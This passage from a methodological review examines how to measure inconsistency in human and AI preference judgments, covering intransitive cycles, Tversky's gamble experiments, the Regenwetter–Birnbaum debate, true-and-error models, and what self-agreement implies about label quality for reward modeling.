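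Sparse comparisons can also hide a contradiction. A rater might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A without ever comparing A with C or B with D. There is no complete triad to count, yet no ranking fits the four answers. (Had the rater compared every pair, any longer loop would have included at least one cycle of three.)

Xu, Huang and colleagues, in *HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, measure a rater's inconsistency with a method called HodgeRank. It records each choice as +1 or −1, then scores the items so that the differences between scores match those numbers as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is the rater's inconsistency, which the method splits into a part from cycles of three and a part from longer loops. Xu and colleagues applied it to ten people who had each compared some of the pairs among 16 versions of a video. Two were much more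 inconsistent than the rest, and their records suggested carelessness or a distracting environment.

A perfectly consistent rater can still score above zero. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all three choices count as +1, but no set of item scores can make the three differences equal. The best fit leaves 11% of the sum of squares unexplained. For a perfect ranking of 16 items with every pair compared, the figure is 29%. If the pairs a rater compared form no loops, the rater gets zero however carelessly they chose. The method is useful for comparing raters who saw similar sets of pairs, but no fixed value separates good raters from bad ones.

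A simpler approach is to rank the outputs by the rater's own choices and count how many choices agree with that ranking. Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, did this with five political science students who compared short AI-written replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. There were 130 replies to each of three claims. For each claim, every student judged a different random set of 170 of the 8,385 possible pairs, choosing which reply was more convincing, more emotional and more likely to be shared. Each student's sample for a claim contains about three complete triads, too few to estimate a cycle rate. Kronfeld and colleagues instead ranked the replies by wins minus losses, and found that 83% to 89% of each student's choices agreed with that student's ranking.

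The 83% to 89% match is weak evidence of real preferences, because each reply appeared in only 2.6 comparisons on average and each choice shifts the ranking toward agreeing with it. A student tossing a coin would have matched their own ranking about 81% of the time in this design, counting ties as half a match. Better evidence comes from a test in which Kronfeld and colleagues shuffled the choices 1,000 times to see what chance would produce. The students did significantly better than chance in 34 of 45 combinations of student, claim and question. Building the ranking from some of a student's choices and testing it on the others would have removed most of the inflation in the match rate.

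### Cycle rates measured in people

The largest set of human results on transitivity comes from Wu and colleagues, whose 388 participants completed 1,094 runs of 15 comparisons each. They report how many runs failed the 0.75 threshold, but not the cycle rate.

| What participants compared | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A song at six levels of MP3 compression | 262 | 49% |
| Speech with missing data | 135 | 26% |
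| Video compression methods | 300 | 27% |
| Methods of concealing missing video data | 397 | 54% |

Runs that passed had an average TSR above 0.95. Under the chain formula, this implies that fewer than 2% of their triads were cycles, though the threshold had already excluded runs with many cycles. Nearly 70% of laboratory runs passed, compared with 46% on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and 54% among members of another online community.

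Some of the failures clearly came from guessing, since attentive people with similar error rates would not produce a separate cluster of scores at chance level. But the failure rate also doubled from one task to another. In the study of missing video data, about 35% of crowdsourced runs passed, compared with 69% in the laboratory. Wu and colleagues suggest that the differences between those videos were hard to see and that the laboratory participants had more practice, averaging 138 comparisons each instead of 26. Someone who can't see any difference between six videos will fail about 95% of the time, even when paying close attention.

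Judgments of search results are more often transitive. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, cite an earlier study by Carterette and colleagues in which six trained judges chose the more relevant of two documents. On average, 99% of triads were transitive, and no judge fell below 98%. Because these rates are for individual judges, they are the most direct evidence that careful people can produce very few cycles, at least on a task with a fairly definite criterion.

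Hui and Berberich ran a crowdsourced version with 12 search queries and 12 documents per query. When workers had to choose between two documents, 96% of triads were transitive, ranging from 91% to 100% across queries. When workers could call two documents equivalent, this fell to 75%. Chance explains part of the gap, but kappa, calculated with Amidei's chance levels, still drops from 0.84 to 0.52. The failures were concentrated in triads with at least two ties, of which only 32% were transitive, compared with 98% of triads with no ties. The extra failures when ties were allowed seem to come from small differences adding up rather than from a large number of cycles.

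The 96% describes majority verdicts of at least three people, as in the swap test by Watts and colleagues, not the choices of individual workers. Entirely different people could also have judged each of the three comparisons in a triad. If all the workers had the same underlying ranking and made errors equally often, a 4% cycle rate in votes of three would fit an individual error rate of about 12%. Individual workers would then produce cycles in about 11% of triads.

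There is very little data on cycles in human choices between AI outputs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but it tests transitivity only in AI judges and gives no human rate. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

Many of the collection's preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but got a higher score. Since each comment has a single score, these preferences can't form a cycle, whatever the individual voters thought. No study seems to have published a cycle rate for individual raters comparing chatbot replies, so it is unclear whether their rate is closer to the trained search judges' 1% or the 25% expected from random choices.

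### Triads compared with retests

Amidei's paper proposes using triads instead of retests but presents no data. A retest takes a second round of labeling, which costs money and gives raters more time to become tired, distracted or less strict. Triads need only one session, and they avoid the main memory problem because raters have no earlier answer to copy.

Memory can still affect a rater's choices. Each output in a triad appears twice, so a rater may recognize reply B as the one with the wrong date and mark it down again. If the three pairs come close together, the rater can also work out which answer would be consistent. Spacing the pairs out among other prompts should help with both problems.

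Counting cycles in a single session also can't show whether a rater's choices stay the same over time, which is what a retest measures. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks a random ranking at the start of each run and answers every comparison from it. The judge never produces a cycle, but its answers change between runs. A rater who settles on one idea of "helpful" on Monday and another on Thursday would do much the same. In Pokharel and colleagues' tests of three AI models, Llama had the fewest cycles while Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs, so a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

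Amidei also assumes that the rater applies the same criterion to all three pairs. When raters judge which sentence is more grammatical, a cycle means that at least one choice was wrong. But a rater judging which sentence is better overall can change criteria from pair to pair, as happened with the three tax explanations, and Amidei accepts that the measure is less appropriate then. This is a serious limitation for preference labels, because many labeling projects ask which reply is better overall.

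Iida describes how two fields use the same test for opposite purposes. Researchers who run sensory tests, such as tastings, assume that the items can be ranked and use the number of cycles to check whether the judge is competent. Decision analysts use the number to check whether the items can be ranked at all, taking the judge's competence for granted. A company that removes raters for producing cycles is assuming that the items can be ranked, and it can't check that assumption from the cycle count alone.

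## Telling random error from a real axiom violation

A single mistaken choice can create a cycle, so counting cycles doesn't show whether a person's preferences really violate transitivity. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what evidence would show a real violation, and much of the argument concerns one experiment with five gambles.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles that people would repeat. He made five cards, each showing a prize as a number and the chance of winning it as the black sector of a disc.

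| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Between neighbouring gambles, the 25-cent difference in the prize is obvious, but the difference in the odds, shown on the discs, is easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to ignore the odds and take the larger prize each time. Between a and e, the difference in the odds is too large to ignore, so the same people might choose e.

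Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they made each of the ten comparisons 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction he had predicted.

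Participant 4 explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. He didn't think this would lead to intransitive choices, but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the screening pattern with the original set, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in the odds. He was testing whether reliable cycles were possible, so neither result is an estimate of how common they are.

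### Two definitions of a transitive chooser

Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. His test, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person can fail this test without ever having a cyclic preference. Suppose a rater's idea of a good reply varies, so that they rank three replies A > B > C on a third of days, B > C > A on another third, and C > A > B on the rest. Each day's ranking is transitive, but the rater's majority choices over many days form a cycle, just as the pooled labels of three consistent raters can.

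Regenwetter and colleagues instead test whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. With five options or fewer, one can if and only if every set of three satisfies the triangle inequality:

$$P(ab) + P(bc) - P(ac) \le 1$$

Here $P(ab)$ is the probability of choosing a over b. To see where the limit comes from, suppose a rater ranks A above B on 90% of occasions and B above C on 90%. Each ranking fails on 10% of occasions, so both hold on at least 80%, and on those occasions the rater must also rank A above C.

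| Rater | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves between three rankings | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Holds (sum 1.0) |
| Chooses A over C too rarely | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails (sum 1.1) |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | Holds | Holds (sum 0.5) |

The rater who tosses a coin passes both tests, so passing doesn't show that a rater worked carefully. The rater who switches between rankings passes the triangle inequality and so may be rational, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits that rater's choices.

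### What the reanalysis found

Participant 1's choices break the triangle inequality in six places. For gambles a, c and e, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But each proportion comes from only 20 answers, so the sum has a standard error of about 0.17 and chance could easily account for the excess. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, the p-value for this participant was 0.34. Six of Tversky's eight participants had proportions outside the permitted range, but the violation was statistically significant for only one (p = 0.01).

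Tversky reported significant violations of his own criterion for five participants. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that he used the wrong sampling distribution. They add that Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of the violations was significant under the correct distribution, though few researchers who cited Tversky seem to have noticed this.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student compared three sets of five gambles, with 20 repeats of every pair. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did in the set with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Two significant results in 54 tests is about what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. However, a test with 20 answers per pair would often miss violations as small as participant 1's, so the result is better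 evidence against large violations than against small ones.

The students still produced many cycles. Each student's choices formed 200 triads per set, and about 11% were cycles in the cash sets, compared with under 3% in the other set. One student had 55 cycles in a cash set, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin tosses, but did not significantly violate the triangle inequality. The student who did violate it had 29 and 46 cycles. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) similarly criticize a brain-imaging study for using a descriptive index to identify people with intransitive preferences.

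### Are repeated answers independent?

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Birnbaum accepts the criticism of weak stochastic transitivity but thinks the triangle inequality has the same flaw. Both tests use only the overall proportions, so they lose information about which answers occurred together.

In his example, a person answers three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds, they choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34, they reverse each choice. Every round is intransitive, but the sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which passes. These proportions are almost the same as those of the rater who moves between three rankings.

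The triangle test also assumes that repeated answers are statistically independent, as if the person drew a new ranking for each question. Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 students in the new experiment answered more similarly in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) also describes people who reversed all 20 of their choices between two blocks of questions, which would be extremely unlikely if every answer were a new draw.

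In a reply reprinted in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (Guo, 2018), Guo, Regenwetter and colleagues argue that analysing whole rounds requires its own assumption, that a person's preferences change only between rounds. If a change comes one question before a round ends, someone whose preferences are always cyclic can produce a record in which every round looks transitive.

They also argue that a serious test of transitivity needs five options. With only three, someone choosing at random will usually give transitive answers, so passing the test is weak evidence of transitive preferences. Random choices among five options are rarely transitive, but there are so many possible answer patterns that collecting an average of 25 observations of each would take 256,000 choices from one person.

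Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*, tested the assumption of independence directly by checking whether people switched answers between consecutive showings of a pair as often as they would if their answers were independent. They rejected independence in 17 of 540 tests (about 3%). This only weakly supports the assumption, because each test used 20 answers and could easily miss a slow drift that was visible across all ten pairs. Cha and colleagues also report that Birnbaum's tests, which he had applied to one set of gambles, gave different results for the same people on the other two sets.

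Both sides found little evidence of real cycles with Tversky's gambles, so they largely agree on the main question, though Birnbaum suspects that a small minority of people have them. One student in the new experiment repeated the same cycle of four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. That is hard to dismiss, although Birnbaum notes that there were five ways to choose the four gambles. Some later experiments with other gambles have found stronger evidence of cycles.

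Birnbaum is also unconvinced by Tversky's explanation that people compare gambles one feature at a time. If they did, a feature that is identical in both gambles should not affect the choice. But an estimated 95% of people preferred the gamble with the better consolation prize when both gambles had a 5% chance of their larger prize, and only 7% did when both had a 95% chance.

### The true-and-error model

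Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model, which he traces to work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions, and that each answer departs from them with some probability ε, independently of the other answers. The true preferences may violate an axiom and may change between blocks.

The independence axiom provides a simple example, because testing it takes only two choices. In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices that tempt people to violate the axiom. A common version of this kind of test is:

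| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Choice 2 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

Choice 2 is choice 1 with a 75% chance of winning nothing mixed into both options. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, an expected-utility maximiser prefers the safer option in choice 1 when $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives $0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000)$, so they must also prefer the safer option in choice 2. The axiom therefore permits choosing the safer option both times (safe–safe) or the riskier option both times (risky–risky). In the typical violation, safe–risky, people take the certain $3,000 in choice 1 and the chance at the larger prize in choice 2.

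Suppose ε is 0.15 for both choices. A person who truly prefers the safer option both times will answer safe–risky if they get choice 1 right and slip on choice 2, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75%. If they answer both questions again in the same block, the probability of showing this pattern both times is 0.1275², or 1.6%. The same reasoning gives the figures for the other true patterns:

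| True preferences | Answers safe–risky once | Answers safe–risky both times |
|---|---|---|
| Safe–safe | 12.75% | 1.6% |
| Risky–risky | 12.75% | 1.6% |
| Safe–risky | 72.25% | 52.2% |
| Risky–safe | 2.25% | 0.05% |

If everyone's true preferences obey the axiom, 12.75% of people will appear to violate it with the safe–risky pattern in a single round. If 10% really hold that pattern and the rest obey the axiom, the figure rises to 18.7%. But an error rate of 25% would also produce 18.7% with no real violators, so one round can't distinguish real violations from random error.

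Two rounds make it much easier to tell random error from real violations. With no real violators, 1.6% of people show the safe–risky pattern both times, and with 10% real violators, about 6.7% do. The experimenter can also estimate ε from how often people change their answers between rounds. Detecting the 10% takes roughly 80 people with two rounds. One round would take about 220, even if the experimenter already knew ε.

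The error rates don't have to be equal. If they are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and π is the share of people with each true pattern (S for safe, R for risky), then

$$P(\text{SR twice}) = \pi_{SR}(1-\varepsilon_1)^2(1-\varepsilon_2)^2 + \pi_{SS}(1-\varepsilon_1)^2\varepsilon_2^2 + \pi_{RR}\,\varepsilon_1^2(1-\varepsilon_2)^2 + \pi_{RS}\,\varepsilon_1^2\varepsilon_2^2.$$

Unequal error rates can make slips look like a systematic violation. Suppose everyone truly prefers the safer option in both choices, but slips 5% of the time on choice 1 and 30% of the time on choice 2. In one round, 28.5% will pick the safe option on choice 1 and the risky one on choice 2, and only 3.5% will do the reverse. Birnbaum describes a similar dispute over transitivity. Some economists took an imbalance between two opposite cycles as evidence of real intransitivity, and others replied that unequal error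 rates could produce it. The same objection applies to Tversky's argument that random choices would have produced cycles equally in both directions.

### How often people reverse risky choices

Economists have long collected repeated choices between gambles, partly to measure this noise. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 100 pairwise questions on two occasions to compare expected utility theory with alternative theories.

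Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, asked 327 people to make all ten comparisons among versions of Tversky's gambles, with prizes 100 times larger, and then to make them again. According to counts Birnbaum later published, between 7% and 22% of people changed their answer, depending on the pair, with an average of 16%. The average was 21% for pairs of neighbouring gambles and 13% for the other pairs. Birnbaum's separate estimates of ε for each pair run from 0.04 to 0.13.

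The extra reversals between similar gambles look more like the result of weak preferences than of misclicks, so "error" in this model covers both. The model separates stable preferences from everything else but doesn't distinguish between the different sources of error.

After allowing for these errors, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% of people had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analysed. The estimate depends on true preferences staying fixed while people answered both sets of questions. Birnbaum's counts cast slight doubt on this, because 294 of the 527 reversals went from the riskier gamble to the safer one and 233 went the other way. He tested each pair separately and found no imbalance significant at the 1% level.

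Error rates also varied greatly between people. Birnbaum split the group into 183 people with at most one reversal and 144 with more. Estimated error rates were at most 4% in the first group and ranged from 9% to 32% in the second. Sorting people by their reversals is bound to produce some difference, but probably not one this large.

A model that gives everyone the same ε can therefore indicate violators who don't exist. For example, suppose half of a group never slips, the other half slips 30% of the time, and everyone's true preferences obey the independence axiom. The resulting reversal rate of 21% implies an ε of about 0.12, which predicts that 1.1% of people will show the safe–risky pattern twice. Because 2.2% actually will, the model would wrongly estimate that about 2% of the group are real violators. The same error could occur with a mix of careful and careless raters.

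### Switching on purpose and revising choices

Some people change their answers deliberately. In a 2017 experiment, the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people questions about gambles, repeated them several times in a row, and told people in advance that they would do so. A large majority still gave different answers to at least one question. Forgetting can't explain this, and carelessness seems unlikely when the repeats are obvious.

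An expected-utility maximiser gains nothing by switching between two gambles when the choice is repeated. The utility of tossing a coin between them is the average of their utilities, which can't be higher than that of the better gamble. Someone who is exactly indifferent may as well toss the coin, but actively preferring to mix the two violates the independence axiom. Switching could therefore be a real violation that the true-and-error model would record as noise.

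Raters have less reason to do this because they don't receive the reply they choose, so they have nothing to hedge. But a rater who finds two replies equally good and has no tie option might alternate between them to be fair. They could do this deliberately only if they recognized the repeat, which is another reason to disguise repeated items.

Researchers can also show people their conflicting choices and ask whether they want to change them. In a 2022 experiment, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck had people select the axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then choose between gambles. Participants whose choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected could reconsider. Many endorsed the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit them, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes.

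Not everyone reacts this way to a cycle. In a second experiment by Tversky, one participant looked at his intransitive choices and said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When Tversky explained the rule that could have produced them, the participant called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it before.

A labeling project could borrow the method by showing a rater all three labels in a cycle and asking whether any of them is wrong. A rater who immediately spots a misreading has probably made a slip, while one who defends all three choices may have a stable cyclic preference. But raters who think the company is grading them on consistency have an incentive to change a label even if they believe it is right. Including some transitive triads and telling raters they can leave the labels unchanged would help.

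### Stable cycles in comparisons of AI outputs

Tversky's second experiment is closer to preference labeling than his first because it involved no gambles. Students chose between two college applicants at a time, each with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He expected them to ignore small differences in ability and choose based on the other two qualities, but to choose based on ability when the difference was large.

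In his second experiment, Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and built new applicant profiles based on how large a difference each student seemed to ignore. Two weeks later, the students made every comparison among five applicants three times. Their majority choices were intransitive in 30.7% of triads, compared with the 19.9% he would have expected if their preferences were transitive and their answers varied randomly. As in the first experiment, he had selected people likely to produce cycles, and the instructions came close to suggesting that they ignore small differences. Regenwetter and colleagues did not reanalyse these data because three answers per comparison were too few for their test.

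A rater could easily apply a similar rule to AI replies. Suppose reply A has three factual errors and is the clearest, B has two and is less clear, and C has one and is the least clear. The rater isn't sure of having found every error, so they ignore a difference of one and choose the clearer reply. They therefore prefer A to B and B to C. But A has two more errors than C, so they prefer C to A. The rater would give these answers every time and could easily defend each one.

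A cycle can also arise when a rater takes every difference into account. Suppose the rater finds large gaps in accuracy especially serious, and so weighs accuracy by the square of the difference but clarity by the difference itself. If B is one point more accurate than A but 1.5 points less clear, A beats B by 1.5 to 1. If C differs from B in the same way, B beats C by the same margin. But C is two points more accurate than A and three points less clear, so C beats A by 4 to 3.

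Tversky proved that this problem is general. When people compare options one criterion at a time and add up the advantages, transitivity with three or more criteria is guaranteed only if each advantage is strictly proportional to the difference between the options on that criterion. With two criteria, the advantages need not be proportional, but they must follow the same curve apart from a change of units.

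He also suggested that people are more likely to form an overall judgment of each option if they see the options one at a time, and more likely to compare features if they see one feature at a time. By this reasoning, a form that asks which reply is more accurate, then which is clearer, and then which is better overall might produce more cycles than one that asks for a separate score for each reply. But because separate scores can't form a cycle, they don't show whether the rater's direct choices would be transitive.

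Amidei argues that cycles caused by raters shifting between criteria are not strictly a failure of internal stability. Collecting more labels won't remove these cycles, but a company may be able to remove them by telling raters how to weigh accuracy against clarity. The labels would then fit a single score more easily, but they would reflect the company's priorities as well as the raters'.

Ordinary labeling doesn't test the independence axiom. To test it, a company would have to describe chatbots that sometimes fail. One might, for example, always give an adequate answer, while another gives an excellent answer 80% of the time and a useless one otherwise. The rater would choose between these two, then between versions of the same two chatbots that are unavailable three quarters of the time. This is the Allais problem with answers in place of money, and raters would have to answer both questions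 at least twice.

### What the data would need

Repeats help with triads for the same reason. At an error rate of 15%, random errors turn a transitive triad into a cycle 12.75% of the time, but into the same cycle twice only 1.2% of the time. A rater with a true cyclic preference has a 38% chance of showing it both times. True cycles will often fail to appear twice, but a cycle that does appear twice is good evidence of a stable preference, unless such preferences are extremely rare.

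Measuring how common true cycles are takes a lot of labels. If 5% of triads reflected true cycles, the share showing the same cycle twice would rise from 1.2% to 3.0%. Detecting that difference would take over 300 triads, or around 2,000 comparisons. A company could spread these over many raters, but it would then learn little about any one rater.

The existing datasets each lack something that this test requires:

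| Dataset | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Several raters' judgments of each pair of replies | A third reply to complete a triad, and planned repeats |
| PRISM | Several replies to the same message, scored by one person | Direct pairwise choices and planned repeats |
| The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Repeated choices between AI replies | Triads, and more than ten people |
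| The kidney-allocation studies | Up to 20 answers to the same choice from one person | AI replies, and recurring choices that form triads |
| Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment | Complete sets of pairs, 20 times per person | AI replies |

AI judges are much easier to test, because researchers can ask them the same question as often as they like. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven language models compare every pair in sets of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. The study's criterion was stricter than either test of Tversky's gambles. If a model favours A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices, which Bradley–Terry also requires. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than random variation around a single ranking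 could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

Chawla and colleagues also found that human answers to one of the four tasks, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, fitted a mixture of rankings. But the data came from existing crowdsourced collections that pool many people's answers. We would expect a mixture if people disagree with each other, so the result doesn't show that any individual moves between rankings or has cyclic preferences.

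## What an inconsistency rate says about label quality

Two rounds of labels are enough to estimate how much of a rater's work is noise, though they don't show where the noise comes from. For example, the hate-speech retest by Abercrombie and colleagues gave raters only two options and found 74.5% self-agreement and 64.2% agreement between raters.

### From agreement rates to an accuracy ceiling

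Suppose every label departs from the rater's stable view with the same probability ε, independently of every other label. The mismatch formula for repeat items then gives

$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = 0.255, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-0.51}}{2} = 0.15.$$

A model that perfectly predicted a rater's stable view of every text would still match a single new label from that rater only 85% of the time.

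Raters also hold different views. Let *q* be the share of texts on which two raters' stable views coincide. Their labels match if the views coincide and both raters or neither made an error, or if the views differ and exactly one did:

$$0.642 = 0.745\,q + 0.255\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.642-0.255}{0.745-0.255} \approx 0.79.$$

So two raters' labels differ on 36% of texts, but their stable views differ on only about 21%.

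Most models give everyone the same answer, so their ceiling is below 85%. Here, the best such model would match a randomly chosen rater's fresh label between 70% and 77% of the time. It would be 70% if raters are unanimous about some texts and evenly split on the others, and 77% if the minority is the same size on every text.

Developers often miss this limit because they test a model against the majority label. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes disagreement deconvolution, which compares predictions with each rater's stable opinion and gives much lower scores on some tasks. In the hate-speech example, a classifier that always gave the majority's stable opinion would score 100% against that opinion but match an individual rater's stable opinion on only 79% to 88% of texts.

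A rater who often differs from the majority isn't necessarily careless, and the 79% doesn't show whether raters' differences depend on which group they belong to. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) addresses this by estimating each rater's competence and a separate answer for each group of raters.

### Unequal errors, memory and changes of mind

The estimate of ε is too low if some texts are harder than others. The table shows the estimates under this and other assumptions, all of which fit the same two agreement rates.

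| Assumption | Average error rate | Best possible match with a rater's fresh label | Two raters' stable views coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent errors | 15% | 85% | 79% |
| 5% errors on 60% of texts, 45% on the rest | 21% | 79% | 79% (mainly the easier texts) |
| Firm views on 49% of texts, coin tosses on the rest | 25.5% | 74.5% | 79% (only texts with firm views) |
| Equal errors, 17% of second labels copied from memory | 19% | 81% | 87% |
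| Equal errors, 5% of views changed between rounds | 13% | 87% | 76% |

Assuming that errors cluster on hard texts is more realistic than assuming the same error rate for every text, since the hate-speech raters tended to contradict themselves on the same texts they disagreed with each other about. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also describes noise in preference data as dependent on the item, with more disagreement on ambiguous prompts. If errors cluster, the 79% gives almost no information about the hard texts, because the calculation in effect weights each text by (1−2ε)², which is 0.81 when the error rate ε is 5% and 0.01 when it is 45%.

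Which items are hard to label depends partly on the labeling format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of AI replies, both by scoring each reply separately and by choosing between the two. The sets of items that caused strong disagreement in each format overlapped by only 25%. Only two raters judged each pair, so the measure is noisy and probably understates the overlap.

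The same rater's preference (one reply, the other or neither) matched across the two formats 60% of the time. Two different raters who both chose directly matched 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore altered the answers almost as much as changing the rater did. If "neither" counts as agreeing with any answer, the gap widens, with 88% agreement for the same rater and 81% for different raters.

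Raters who copy their earlier answers from memory look more reliable and more different from one another than they are. The 17% in the table is Schwarz and colleagues' estimate for repeats within a single session, so the effect on the hate-speech retest should be smaller.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the estimation method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that correcting for rater noise lowers the ceiling under a simple estimator but can raise it under two others. Its rule is to state what share of the ceiling a classifier reaches only if the claim holds at the conservative end of every estimate, and otherwise to give a range. That rule seems right for preference labels too, since their error structure is at least as uncertain.

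### What majority voting removes

Random errors partly cancel when several people label the same item. If three raters share a view and each errs 15% of the time, their majority is wrong 6.1% of the time, because at least two must err on the same item. With five raters, the majority's error rate falls to 2.7%, and with 22 it would be about one in ten thousand.

The majority verdict of the 22 hate-speech raters was much less steady than that. It stayed the same on 88.4% of texts, about what we would expect from three raters who shared a view. The other 19 add so little because the raters held different views. If 12 of them think a text is hateful and 10 don't, random errors will make the majority vote "not hateful" about a third of the time.

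Using more raters per item will measure such a division better, but it leaves fewer labels for other items. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, simulations based on five datasets showed that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item. If only the majority's answer matters, a fixed budget is better spent on many items with a few raters each.

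Voting doesn't remove errors that raters share. If everyone misses the same coded slur in 5% of texts, adding raters can't lower the error rate below 5%. Raters will also usually agree with themselves and each other on those texts, so the texts will look easy. Partly shared errors also limit the benefit of adding raters. If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, 22 raters are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than ten.

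The hate-speech study may show such a shared difference. The new majority matched the dataset's original labels on only 71.7% of texts, although the two original raters had reportedly agreed almost perfectly and the new raters saw the same definition of hateful language. If both groups had understood that definition the same way, the noise left in the new majority's labels would have allowed a match of about 94%. Translation explains little of the gap, since the match was 74% for the English texts alone. One group may have been wrong, or each may have had its own consistent idea of hatefulness.

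Working conditions could also bias raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress may change which replies raters reward, and that averaging would not remove a persistent bias of this kind even if raters worked independently. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labeling. Their argument that consistency checks could miss such a bias is still sound, because a rater's repeated labels within the same stressful shift would match, and so would the labels of colleagues under the same pressure.

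### Reliable raters who are wrong

Self-agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy but no useful lower limit. Let *w* be the share of items on which a rater's stable view is wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-w)(1-\varepsilon) + w\,\varepsilon,$$

while self-agreement is still 1 − 2ε(1−ε), whatever *w* is. With ε at 15%, accuracy is 85% if the rater's views are all correct, 78% if a tenth of them are wrong, and 50% if half are. A low self-agreement rate is therefore more informative than a high one, provided that the rater hasn't changed their mind between the two labels.

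No study appears to have tested directly whether raters with higher self-agreement are more accurate on items with known answers. The closest evidence is in a footnote by Abercrombie and colleagues. They excluded six people who missed at least one of eight attention checks, and found that including them left the agreement scores comparable. This is weak evidence that the raters who fail attention checks are not the ones who answer repeated items inconsistently. Even if those six had averaged 60%, the overall figure would have fallen by only three points. A better test would mix repeated items with moderately difficult factual ones and compare each rater's self-agreement with their accuracy.

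Many raters can share a habit that passes every consistency check, such as always picking the longer reply or misreading "helpful". In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons used to train several reward models. When only one of the two replies contained a list or similar structure, that reply was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%.

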